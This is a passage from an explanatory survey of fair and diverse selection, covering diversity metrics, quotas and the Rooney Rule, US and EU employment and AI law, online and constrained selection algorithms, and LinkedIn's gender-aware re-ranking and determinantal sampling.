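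These reasons can support different targets. Concern about exclusion naturally supports a share for each group. The practical case for diversity depends on what the chosen people know or how they think. Drosou and colleagues cite a theorem that diversity matters more than average ability in problem-solving, but the theorem is about diversity in how people approach a problem. It therefore supports a minimum share for women only where women and men tend to approach the problem differently.

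*Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020) separates three ideas that other papers often merge. Heterogeneity is variety of any kind, including differences in background, colour or camera angle. Diversity is variety in characteristics tied to social power, such as gender and race, and a set is more diverse the closer it comes to a target distribution. Inclusion is how well a set represents the person looking at it.

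They illustrate inclusion with a 70-year-old woman with very dark skin who searches for "scientist". The engine has three photographs, all of women, and must show two. Each photograph gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches her on gender, skin tone and age.

| Photograph | Gender | Skin tone | Age | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, aged 31 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| B, aged 23 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
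| C, aged 47 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Choosing the pair with the best average score gives A and C. Choosing the pair whose lowest score is highest gives A and B, because C's skin tone score of 0.50 is the lowest in the table. So even when everyone agrees on how to measure inclusion, someone still has to decide whether the average or the worst match matters more. Both pairs match the woman's gender perfectly, but neither is diverse in gender because neither includes a man.

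A diverse set can still portray people badly. In Mitchell's example of results for "construction worker", the men appear in realistic modern settings, while the women appear as toys, in clip art or in nostalgic historical images. All of these images of women would count toward a required minimum number of women.

Mitchell and colleagues tested whether ordinary people also distinguish diversity from inclusion by asking Mechanical Turk workers to compare sets of stock photographs for eight occupations. The 491 valid responses only partly support the distinction. People rated sets that were both diverse and inclusive highest on both measures, but they rated sets built to be diverse and not inclusive as more inclusive than diverse. Men did this more than women, who tended to rate those sets equally on both. The targets a panel chooses may therefore depend on who sits on it. Mitchell and colleagues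 recommend that experts in the field and a broad range of users consider these choices together.

### When a floor lowers quality and when it raises it

A floor that changes a selection can never raise its total score, because the top-K set already has the highest total. Another objection is that floors can be unfair to individual people. With equal shares in the table above, a man who scores 2.5 loses his place while a woman who scores 1.7 gets one. If they are job applicants, the employer has decided between them by sex, though neither of them made the pool lopsided. Fairness between individuals means treating similar people similarly, and a floor deliberately breaks that rule. This objection matters far less for image search, because a photograph has no claim to a place on a page.

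Kleinberg and Raghavan add that the floor may hurt the people it is meant to help. An all-majority shortlist may contain the strongest candidates, especially when few people from other groups applied. A rule that puts weaker candidates in front of a hiring committee can reinforce the stereotypes it was supposed to reduce.

All of this assumes that the score is right. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of a biased hiring committee shows what happens when the score is wrong. The committee chooses K finalists from $n$ majority applicants and $\alpha n$ minority applicants, and it marks down minority applicants by a factor of $\beta$. Each applicant's true potential exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-(1+\delta)}$, so a small $\delta$ means that a few people are far better than the rest. The Rooney Rule changes the result only when all K finalists would otherwise come from the majority, in which case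 the highest-ranked minority applicant replaces the lowest-ranked finalist.

The calculation is simplest when K is 2 and the bias is total, so that the committee ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant. Let $z$ be the expected potential of the best majority applicant. The second-best has an expected potential of $\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}z$, and the best minority applicant has $\alpha^{1/(1+\delta)}z$. The rule swaps one for the other, so it raises expected quality exactly when

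$$\alpha > \left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1+\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 1$ the right-hand side is 1/4, so the rule helps if there is more than one minority applicant for every four majority applicants. The right-hand side is always below about 0.37, so if the ratio of minority to majority applicants is above that, the rule helps against total bias for every $\delta$.

When the bias is smaller, the committee may have rejected a minority applicant for good reason, so the rule helps only if the bias exceeds a threshold. Kleinberg and Raghavan's general formula gives this threshold for two finalists. For $\delta = 1$ and equal numbers of applicants, $\beta$ must exceed about 1.85, which means the committee sees minority applicants as little more than half as good as they are. With half as many minority applicants the threshold is about 2.9, and with 30% as many it is about 8.9. The gain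 is also an average, and with total bias and half as many minority applicants, the new finalist is better than the one they replace only 56% of the time.

The result requires both groups to have the same distribution of true potential. Kleinberg and Raghavan chose this case partly because real differences between groups often seem small compared with the effects of bias. They also assume many applicants and few finalists, although their approximation is accurate with about 50 applicants. The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. If potential has an upper limit, the groups are equal in size and the committee picks two finalists from a large enough pool, the rule helps against any bias that keeps minority applicants' estimates below that limit.

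The evidence from the Rooney Rule in practice is more about representation than quality. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) cites a rise in the share of African-American head coaches in the NFL from 6% to 22% between 2002 and 2006, which is a change from two coaches to seven in a league of 32 teams. In 2020 the league raised the rule's minimum to two candidates (*The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias*, 2020).

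Celis and colleagues also work out how high a floor should be. If both groups have the same distribution of true quality, then on average the best possible selection contains each group in proportion to its share of the pool, whatever that distribution is. A floor at that share therefore corrects the bias without anyone needing to know how large the bias is. Suppose 500 men and 500 women have true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a biased judge rates each woman at half her true quality. The judge's first 100 choices are all men, with an average quality of 0.90. A floor of 50 women raises the average to 0.95.

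One test of the idea used scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), treating them as true ability and adding an artificial bias against women. The two groups' score distributions differed, with men averaging 30.8 and women 21.2. Setting a floor on women's share of the selection still improved it, as long as the floor did not exceed their share of the applicants. The test shows that the method tolerates unequal groups, but because the bias was simulated, it gives no evidence about how biased real judges are.

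Their other test concerned a real policy. In 2011 women were 23% of those who sat the exam and less than 10% of those admitted. In 2018 the institutes created extra seats so that women would make up at least 14% of each course. Celis and colleagues assumed that the exam understated women's ability enough to explain the whole difference in average scores. Under that assumption, raising the minimum share of women increased the average ability of admitted students until women reached about 20%. They acknowledge that the same minimum would lower average ability if the scores were accurate.

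This argument supports only one of the four targets. If the scores are biased and the groups are equally good, the page in the first example should have about 10 women. A target of 20 or 50 needs a different justification, such as giving viewers an accurate picture of the occupation or widening their idea of who can do the job.

### The 80% rule

US employment regulators have long tolerated some difference between groups' selection rates. Under the 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, they compare each group's rate with that of the group selected most often. A rate below 80% of the highest is evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group, even if unintentionally. For example, an employer that hires 50% of the men who apply should hire at least 40% of the women who apply. An employer that falls short can still defend its test by showing that it measures something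 the job requires.

The rule compares selection rates, so its baseline is the pool. The page of 100 photographs passes if it has between 9 and 12 women. With fewer, women's chance of selection falls below 80% of men's, and with more, men's chance falls below 80% of women's. A page with 20 women matches women's share of the occupation but fails the rule, because a photograph of a man would have only 44% of the chance of a photograph of a woman.

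The rule works poorly for small numbers. In the earlier case of 30 jobs and 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority, the employer fails the rule if it hires four or fewer minority applicants. Even if both groups score equally well, chance alone produces that result about 24% of the time. Ratios have a similar problem when a group is scarce. Arbuzov divides a favoured group's share of hires by its share of applicants and finds that the same bias gives a higher ratio when that group is smaller, although it changes fewer hiring decisions.

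In the noisy-score model of Emelianov and colleagues, a looser rule such as the 80% rule gives lower average quality than requiring equal selection rates, but never lower than having no rule.

### What current law allows

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting hiring test scores or using different cutoffs according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A binding floor on test results amounts to a separate cutoff for each group, as the table of targets shows, so it conflicts with the Act.

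Voluntary plans that avoid this have more legal leeway. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a company's plan to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce. This real-world target also determined when the plan would end. *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) upheld a plan that treated sex as one factor among several in promotions. On 30 June 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator, withdrew its 1979 guidelines on such plans. Both rulings still stand (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). Voluntary plans remain legal, but employers can no longer rely on the guidelines for protection, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*.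 The EEOC argued that the guidelines created unequal standards for majority-group employees, which is a legal version of the objection to treating individuals by group.

The 80% rule is also losing its official standing. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines are inconsistent with civil rights law, and the federal personnel office removed them from its own regulations effective 31 July. The EEOC plans to rescind them too. National Law Review reports that the agency had not yet issued the final rule, which was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. The Civil Rights Act's ban on unjustified adverse impact would remain. Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription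 for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this ban is one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated screening. DLA Piper's *US federal* bulletins advise employers to keep monitoring adverse impact despite the Justice Department's challenge.

The law allows less in university admissions. The Supreme Court rejected racial quotas in 1978, and in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) it ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina for using race as a factor in admissions. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. A floor by race in the constrained selection problem would therefore be unlawful at an American university, whatever the target share.

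European law accepts numerical targets in some settings. A 2022 directive set a target for large listed companies of 40% of non-executive board seats, or 33% of all board seats, for the under-represented sex by the end of June 2026. Companies that fall short must favor that sex when choosing between equally qualified candidates, a tie-break that does not lower measured quality.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires representative training data for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or decide university admissions, but sets no numerical target. Under Article 10, the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. The baseline is therefore the population the system will affect, so a dataset that accurately mirrors a skewed pool could fail to meet the requirement. Developers must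 also look for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. To do so they may, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity, which they would otherwise have little legal basis to use.

The Act originally applied these duties to hiring and education systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Article 10 does not apply to a general-purpose model as such, so a company that trains an image-text model on a billion pairs from the web has no duty under that article to balance the data. A developer who builds a hiring tool on the model would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

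## How are the best items chosen when every group is known?

Given a minimum and maximum for each group, the task is to find the selection with the highest total score that stays within those limits. This is easy when every item belongs to exactly one group, but can become very hard when items belong to several. Both cases assume the group labels are correct; uncertain labels change the problem.

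Stoyanovich and colleagues illustrate the easy case with twelve items, six blue and six red, scored from 9 down to 1. The selection must contain three items, with one or two of each colour. The four highest scores are a blue 9, a blue 8, a blue 7 and a red 6. Top-K selection would take the three blue items, for a total of 24. The best selection within the limits is the blue 9, the blue 8 and the red 6, for a total of 23.

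Their algorithm finds this selection in one pass down the sorted list. It first subtracts the sum of the floors from K. The difference, called the slack, is the number of places that no group has reserved, which is 3 - 2 = 1 here. It then treats each item in turn:

1. If the item's group is still below its floor, accept the item.
2. If the group has reached its floor but not its ceiling, and some slack remains, accept the item and reduce the slack by one.
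3. Otherwise skip the item.

The blue 9 fills the blue floor, and the blue 8 uses the slack. The algorithm skips the blue 7 because blue has reached its ceiling. The red 6 fills the red floor, and the algorithm stops after looking at four of the twelve items.

Stoyanovich and colleagues state without proof that no other valid selection scores higher, but the argument is short. Replacing a chosen item with a better one from the same group changes no group's count, so the best selection takes each group's top scorers. It therefore includes the top $L_g$ items of every group $g$, where $L_g$ is the floor. The other places can go only to items ranked between $L_g + 1$ and $U_g$ in their own groups, where $U_g$ is the ceiling. The single pass takes the required top $L_g$ items from each group and fills the other places with the highest scorers among the items still allowed, which gives the highest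 possible total.

The algorithm may have to read the whole list if a group's members are all near the bottom. This rarely happened on four real datasets of 357 to 11,341 people, which included astronauts ranked by hours in space and the richest Americans ranked by wealth.

### Choosing while items are still arriving

An employer often has to answer each applicant before seeing the next one. In the simplest version, called the secretary problem, N candidates arrive in random order, the employer can hire one, and every refusal is final. The standard strategy is to interview and refuse some candidates during a warm-up period, then hire the first later candidate who is better than everyone before them.

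If the warm-up covers half of the candidates, the strategy finds the best one at least a quarter of the time, because it succeeds whenever the second-best candidate falls in the first half and the best in the second. A shorter warm-up does better. Suppose it covers a fraction $x$ of the candidates and the best candidate arrives after a fraction $t$. The employer hires that person only if the best of the earlier arrivals fell within the warm-up, which has probability $x/t$. Averaging over all arrival times gives

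$$\int_x^1 \frac{x}{t}\,dt = x \ln\frac{1}{x}.$$

This is largest at $x = 1/e$, or about 37%, and the chance of hiring the best candidate is then also $1/e$.

Stoyanovich and colleagues extend the strategy to K places with floors and ceilings. They run a separate warm-up for each group, covering the first $1/e$ of its members, and use the best scores in it as thresholds for the group's floor places. Another warm-up, over the first $1/e$ of all arrivals, sets thresholds for the slack places. When a group has just enough members left to reach its floor, the algorithm accepts them whatever their scores. It therefore needs to know in advance how many members of each group will arrive. This is often reasonable for job applicants, who may declare their group when they apply.

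Their example uses the same twelve scores in random order, but the colours are assigned differently, so 9, 8 and 7 is now a valid choice. Each colour's warm-up covers two items, with top scores of 6 for blue and 4 for red. A blue 8 arrives fourth, exceeds the 6 and fills the blue floor. A red 9 arrives ninth and fills the red floor. The slack place is open to either colour, with a threshold of 8, the best score among the first four arrivals. When the 7 arrives near the end, it is below that threshold, so the algorithm skips it and then has to take the last item, a 5. The total is 22, while the best possible is 24.

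A variant of the algorithm uses waiting lists, as colleges do in admissions. It keeps a list of each group's best members so far, up to the group's ceiling. It stops once enough good items have arrived after the warm-ups, then applies the single-pass method to the lists. On the same sequence, it stops after nine items and chooses 9, 8 and 6, for a total of 23. It usually beats the strict version but can do worse because it may stop sooner.

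### How long a warm-up, and for whom

In one experiment, Stoyanovich and colleagues selected two women and two men from the 400 richest Americans, of whom only 27 were women. They shuffled the list 100 times for each setting. To measure accuracy, they subtracted the lowest score from every item's score, then divided the selected items' total by the best total the limits allow. With full warm-ups, the algorithm rejected the first 9 women and the first 137 men. The waiting-list version often matched the best possible selection. The strict version did fairly well, but its accuracy varied widely on the runs that reached the end of the list, where it had to accept whoever came last.

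Cutting the warm-ups to a quarter or a sixteenth of their length often gave similar accuracy with far fewer interviews. The $1/e$ rule maximises the worst-case chance of finding the single best candidate, but an employer who would be content with one of the best can start hiring earlier.

Each group needs its own warm-up when the groups have different ranges of scores. Stoyanovich and colleagues generated 5,000 items in group A with scores between 0 and 0.5, and 5,000 in group B with scores between 0.5 and 1. Each group had to get half of the places. With one shared warm-up, all the thresholds came from group B, so no item from A could pass. The algorithm filled A's places with the last A items to arrive. Their scores would average about 0.25, while the best A items scored close to 0.5. Accuracy was lower for both groups than with separate warm-ups, and lower for A than for B in every case.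 An employer who made this mistake would meet the quota by choosing minority applicants arbitrarily, and might then conclude that quotas bring in weak candidates.

Results are still less predictable when a group is small, even with separate warm-ups. When the strict algorithm chose 10 items in proportion to the pool, the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 0.14 if the lower-scoring group made up half of the pool and about 0.28 if it made up a tenth and so got one place.

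The 2018 algorithm has a proven guarantee for each group's floor places, but the argument that the same guarantee holds for the slack places is brief. Results from September 2026 offer a firmer foundation. They concern matroids, which are families of allowed sets with two properties: removing items from an allowed set leaves an allowed set, and if one allowed set is larger than another, some item found only in the larger set can be added to the smaller to form another allowed set. *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) shows that floors and ceilings on separate groups produce a matroid, whose allowed sets are the partial selections that can still grow into a full selection within the limits. The same holds for nested groups, such as countries within continents.

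In 2007 three computer scientists conjectured that, for every matroid, some online algorithm achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible total on average. Singla (2026) proved this with a fraction of 1/4 in *The Matroid Secretary Conjecture is True*. In the same month, *On the Strong Matroid Secretary Conjecture and Beyond* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) proved a fraction of $1/e$, about 37%, for a large class that includes nested group limits, where the best earlier guarantee was about 31%. *Settling the Matroid Secretary Problem* (Huang, 2026), also from that month, proved $1/e$ for every matroid. No algorithm can guarantee more for all matroids, because $1/e$ is already the limit for hiring one person.

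Huang's guarantee also applies to individual items in the best valid selection. Each has at least a 37% chance of acceptance, even if its group's scores are all low, so what happened to group A under the shared warm-up cannot happen to any group. But such an algorithm can leave places empty, so an employer with a strict minimum would need an additional rule for the last arrivals. These are also worst-case figures. Without group limits, the loss from deciding on the spot shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, according to a 2005 result that Singla lists, so it is small when there are many places.

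### Items that belong to several groups

Most people belong to a gender, an age band and an ethnic group at once. When groups overlap like this, the single-pass method can fail even with four candidates. Suppose a panel of two must include a man, a woman, a Black member and a White member. The candidates are a White man scoring 10, a White woman scoring 9, a Black man scoring 9 and a Black woman scoring 1. The single-pass method picks the White man first and must then add the Black woman, for a total of 11. The White woman and the Black man also meet the requirements, and their total is 18.

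Stoyanovich and colleagues suggest treating each combination of attributes as a group, which restores the easy case because the combinations don't overlap. Three racial categories and two genders make six groups. Someone has to set a floor for each of the six, which is stricter than setting a floor for women and one for each race. If the limits apply only to the separate attributes, a computer can try every way of dividing the places among the combinations. For each division, the best choice is the top scorers in each combination. With 100 places, there are 176,851 divisions for four combinations and about $2 \times 10^{18}$ for 16.

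Better methods exist for two attributes. Bredereck and colleagues show that the limits in this case form two overlapping matroids, and that a known method finds the best selection through chains of swaps. The method runs in polynomial time, but the bound on its running time includes a $K N^3$ term, which is $10^{14}$ steps for $K = 100$ places and $N = 10{,}000$ items.

With three attributes, even deciding whether a valid selection exists is NP-hard, so every known method becomes impractically slow on the worst cases. The proof uses a puzzle in which every item has one label from each of three lists and the selection must contain every label exactly once. *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2017) finds the same boundary in the number of groups each item belongs to. Its exact method works when a selection's score is the sum of its items' scores and no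 item belongs to more than two groups. With three or more groups per item, the problem stays NP-hard even if the selection may break the limits by a constant factor.

These results matter less in practice than they seem to. In the hard puzzles the number of labels grows with K, while a shortlist with limits on gender, age and ethnicity might have ten or fifteen labels however long it is. Bredereck and colleagues prove that when there are few labels, the running time stays manageable as the pool grows. Loose limits also make the problem easier. Celis and colleagues note that if each group's share of the committee may differ from its share of the pool by up to five percentage points, a random committee is likely to meet the limits. Where a valid selection exists, their approximate method finds a selection with nearly the best total, but it breaks each limit by a small factor.

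Online selection with overlapping groups has weaker guarantees. Singla also gives an algorithm for several matroids at once, such as upper limits on both gender and age, but the guaranteed fraction of the best total falls roughly with the cube of the number of matroids. *Diversity-Fair Online Selection* (Hu, 2025) drops the assumption of random order and lets an adversary choose the sequence. The recruiter knows only how many candidates will contribute to each of $d$ dimensions, such as demographic groups or skills, and tries to raise the utility of the worst-served dimension. No algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, and Hu's achieves $1/(4(2+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{d})$, which is under 4% for four dimensions. Real applicants are unlikely to arrive in the worst possible order, so the figure mainly shows how much the earlier guarantees depend on random arrival. *Fairness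 in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2025) instead considers groups of voters, who score each arriving candidate and whose preferences the final selection should represent.

### Who gets passed over within a group

When each item belongs to one group, the best valid selection always contains the top members of every group, but when groups overlap it may not. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) gives an example of choosing a committee of four from twelve candidates.

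| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

The committee must have two men, two women and at least one member of each race. The highest-scoring committee that meets these limits is A, B, G and K, with a total of 373. It includes the two best men, who are also the two best White candidates. It leaves out the two strongest women (C and D), the two strongest Black candidates (E and F) and the two strongest Asian candidates (I and J). The limits are meant to help under-represented groups, but here they exclude the strongest candidates in those groups. The committee of A, C, E and K scores 372 and includes the top man, woman, White candidate and Black candidate.

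Yang and colleagues measure this kind of unfairness in two ways. One divides the lowest accepted score in a group by the highest rejected score. The other starts from each chosen member and looks at everyone in the group who scored at least as high. It divides the total score of the chosen people among them by the total score of all of them, and the lowest such fraction is the group's result. A group whose best members all got in has a result of 1. Applied to the two committees, with E ranked just ahead of F, this measure gives:

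| Group | A, B, G, K (373) | A, C, E, K (372) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Women | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| White | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Black | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Asian | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Giving up one point spreads the burden more evenly, but the Asian candidates gain nothing, because K still takes a place ahead of I and J.

To spread the burden systematically, Yang and colleagues write the selection as an integer program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of yes-or-no variables within linear limits. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the committee includes candidate $i$, $s_i$ the candidate's score, and $\lambda$ the highest score in the pool divided by the lowest. For each group $v$, the program adds a number $a_v$ for the lowest accepted score and $b_v$ for the highest rejected score. It requires, for every candidate $i$ in the group,

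$$a_v \le (\lambda - (\lambda - 1)x_i)\,s_i, \qquad b_v \ge (1 - x_i)\,s_i, \qquad a_v \ge q_v b_v.$$

If the committee includes candidate $i$, the first condition becomes $a_v \le s_i$, so $a_v$ cannot exceed any accepted score. If the committee leaves out $i$, the right-hand side is at least the highest score in the pool, so the condition has no effect. The second condition similarly makes $b_v$ at least as high as every rejected score. The third then guarantees group $v$ a ratio of at least $q_v$.

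A search finds the values of $q_v$ by solving the program repeatedly. It finds the largest value that every group can reach together, fixes that value for the group that cannot go higher, and continues with the others. The method gives priority to the worst-off group, then the next worst-off, and so on.

One test used 5,110 people from an American survey of medical care, with the number of medical visits as the score and limits on eight racial groups and two age bands. Without balancing, some groups had results below 0.1 on both measures, and young people and American Indians fared worst. A young American Indian counts towards two minimums at once, so the program tended to choose people with that combination even if their scores were low, which left more places for high scorers from other groups. Balancing raised the results of the worst-off groups and lowered those of some others, especially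 White people.

The diversity limits lowered the total score by 28% to 34% on these data, and balancing lowered it by a further 1% to 7%. On a set of 51 computer science departments, scored by publications and grouped by size and region, the limits lowered the score by 11% to 20%, and balancing by up to 9% more. Most of the loss therefore came from the limits. The solver took at most a few minutes, although the problem is NP-hard in general.

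### Recruiter search at LinkedIn

LinkedIn has used a method of this family at full scale in Recruiter, which companies use to search for candidates among hundreds of millions of members. Because the results are ranked, the limits have to hold at every length of the list. If the target is 40% women, the first 10 results should include four women, the first 20 should include eight, and so on.

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the algorithm. At each position, it checks whether any groups are about to fall below their floors. If so, it places the highest-scoring remaining candidate from those groups. If not, it places the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group below its ceiling. The method always meets the floors for up to three groups if each has enough candidates. With four or more it can fail, because several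 floors may rise at the same position. LinkedIn applied it only to gender and set each gender's target to its share of all the candidates who matched the recruiter's search criteria, so the targets varied from search to search.

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed the re-ranked results to a random half of its Recruiter users and the original ranking to the other half. The test covered hundreds of thousands of users.

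| | Original ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-off gender in the top 100 | -0.259 | -0.011 |
| Messages sent and messages accepted | baseline | within 1% |

Skew is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a gender's share of the results to its target share. An average of -0.259 means that the worse-off gender typically had about 77% of its target share. Re-ranking raised this to about 99%. Unlike the audits of image search, this test compares the selection with the pool it came from, so it measures the effect of the ranking itself.

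The rise from 33% to 95% looks larger than it is because the test for a representative list is strict. If the pool is evenly split, every successive pair of places must hold one man and one woman, which a ranking that ignored gender would almost never produce over a hundred places. The skew is better evidence, because chance alone would give an average of about -0.1 if men made up half or four fifths of the pool. The original ranking therefore under-represented one gender by more than chance.

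The re-ranking made no statistically significant difference to messages sent and accepted, and LinkedIn extended it to all Recruiter users worldwide. Geyik and colleagues report no figures on who was hired, although the ranking model was meant to predict successful hires.

Geyik and colleagues re-ranked the finished list instead of changing the model or its training data. The same component can therefore work with any model and run after other rules that alter the list, such as one that removes people who already work at the recruiter's company. Matching the qualified pool was also easy to explain to customers, and a recruiter who had looked up the gender balance of a talent pool would find the same balance in the top results. But any target taken from the pool also preserves the pool's imbalance.

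## How can a set be both varied and representative?

The methods in the previous section use a separate score for each item. A page of 100 photographs can therefore reach the highest possible total, meet every floor and ceiling, and still show 100 people at the same kind of desk. Avoiding this repetition requires a measure of feature diversity, meaning how much the chosen items differ in measured features, such as words, colours or positions on a map, regardless of their groups.

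### Three ways to measure variety

Maximal marginal relevance builds a list one document at a time and marks a document down if it resembles one already on the list. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed it for re-ranking search results and choosing passages for summaries. Let $S$ be the documents chosen so far, $r_i$ the similarity of document $i$ to the query, and $s_{ij}$ the similarity of documents $i$ and $j$. The next document is the one with the largest value of

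$$\lambda r_i - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S} s_{ij}.$$

The designer sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the method is plain top-K selection, and lower values give more weight to novelty.

Suppose a search about a court ruling finds three news stories. Story A has a relevance of 0.90. Story B is a lightly edited copy of A, with a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity to A of 0.95. Story C covers reactions abroad, with a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity to A of 0.20. A ranks first because it is the most relevant and the list is still empty. Whether B or C ranks second depends on $\lambda$.

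| | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.425 - 0.475 = -0.05 | 0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20 |
| $\lambda = 0.8$ | 0.68 - 0.19 = 0.49 | 0.48 - 0.04 = 0.44 |

The method picks story C at 0.5 and the near-copy at 0.8, and the two tie at 0.75. It never revises a choice, so the first document influences all the later ones.

Other measures rate a finished set. One is the smallest distance between any two of its items, and max-min diversification means looking for the K items that make this distance as large as possible. Maximising the sum of the distances between all pairs instead favours items at the edges. If the items lie on a line at 0, 1, 3, 7, 9 and 10 and we choose four, the largest sum comes from 0, 1, 9 and 10, which are two pairs of near neighbours, while max-min diversification chooses 0, 3, 7 and 10. *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (Moumoulidou, McGregor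 and Meliou, 2020) shows the same effect on a map of Boston with 30 candidate sites for 14 bike-sharing stations. Maximising the sum puts the stations on the outskirts of downtown, and maximising the smallest distance spreads them across it.

The last measure is a volume. If each item has a list of feature values, we can draw the list as an arrow from a common origin. Two arrows span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and K arrows span the equivalent shape in K dimensions. The volume is large when the arrows point in very different directions and zero when one of them is a combination of the others. This measure is stricter than comparing items in pairs. Three arrows in one plane, each at 120 degrees to the others, are far apart as pairs but span no volume. A set with more items than features always has volume zero, so in this basic form the measure suits only small selections.

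### Sampling by volume

A determinantal point process chooses a set at random, with probability proportional to its squared volume. According to Kulesza (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, such processes arise in random matrix theory and quantum physics. The name refers to the determinant, which gives the squared volume from a table of similarities. If $M_S$ is the table of dot products between the feature lists of the items in $S$, then

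$$\Pr(S) \propto \det(M_S).$$

With two items, arrows of length 1 and a cosine similarity of $s$, this is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2.$$

Identical items have $s = 1$ and never appear together. Suppose we choose two of three photographs, A, B and C. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and C has a similarity of 0.1 to each. The squared areas are 0.19 for A with B and 0.99 for each pair that includes C. The process therefore picks A and B together about 9% of the time, while a uniformly random choice would do so a third of the time.

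Lengthening an item's arrow also raises the volume, so a designer can use length to make an item more likely to be chosen. Kulesza used this kind of model to choose sentences for summaries of several documents, aiming for sentences that were relevant and did not repeat one another. The model learned from examples how to balance relevance and variety.

None of these formulas takes groups into account, so a varied set can leave a group out entirely. Moumoulidou and colleagues give an example with sets of four Nobel laureates. One set covers a wide range of ages at the time of the award but contains only men. Another has a fair mix of men and women but little variety in age, and a third has both. Treating gender as one more feature in the distance would require someone to decide how many years of age equal a difference in gender. Moumoulidou and colleagues avoid this arbitrary choice by measuring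 variety on the numerical features and setting a fixed count for each group.

### Adding group counts to the volume

Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2016), in *How to be Fair and Diverse?*, combined volume with group counts. Their sampler keeps the determinantal probabilities but gives probability zero to any set with the wrong number of items from a group. They tested it on Google image search results for "Scientist Male", "Scientist Female", "Painter Male" and "Painter Female". The top 200 distinct images for each term formed pools of 400 scientists and 400 painters, and a combined pool of 800. The gender labels came from the search terms, so an image that Google returned by mistake kept the wrong label.

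The features describe small patches of an image, such as edges and corners, and none of them represents gender. Celis and colleagues sorted a sample of 36,000 patches into 256 types and recorded how often each type occurred in each picture. Two pictures count as similar if they contain the same mix of types.

The study compared four ways of drawing a sample and repeated each draw 100 times. The first experiment drew 20 to 100 images from those of the scientists, who were half men and half women.

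| Sampling method | Gender balance | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every set equally likely | Uneven by chance | Low |
| Volume only | Worse than uniform | High |
| Volume within each gender separately, half from each | Exact | Low |
| Volume over whole sets with half from each gender | Exact | High |

Sampling for variety alone thus gave a worse gender balance than random choice, although the pool was evenly split. Random choice is often uneven too, since only about 18% of random samples of 20 from such a pool contain exactly ten women. Because the sampler did worse than that on average, it probably favoured one gender consistently because that gender's pictures varied more in their patches. Adding a variety measure to improve representation may therefore make it worse.

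The fixed counts restored the balance, and the volume did not differ significantly from that of the unrestricted sampler. Sampling each gender separately also met the counts but gave less variety, because the two halves of the sample could repeat each other, for example by including a man and a woman photographed in the same laboratory.

The second experiment used all 800 images and samples of 10 to 50. The counts fixed the numbers of men and women, but Celis and colleagues measured balance over all four categories. The sampler with joint counts produced more balanced samples than the other three methods, and sampling each gender separately produced the least balanced. Balancing gender alone therefore does not ensure balance between professions, which also depends on how the algorithm fills the places within each group.

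In the third experiment, the pool held all 400 images of women and only enough images of men to make up between 10% and 50% of the total. The sampler with counts had to include 20 men in each sample of 40. At 10%, the pool had only about 44 images of men, so this sampler had to take nearly half of them, however alike they were, and the unrestricted sampler reached a significantly larger volume. As the share of men fell, the unrestricted sampler's gender balance dropped rapidly, while that of the sampler with counts stayed fairly stable. Celis and colleagues expect the gap in volume to close if the smaller group has more images, even at the same share of the pool.

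Their figures for balance need some care. They define balance as the Shannon entropy of the group shares,

$$-\sum_{g=1}^{p} s_g \ln s_g,$$

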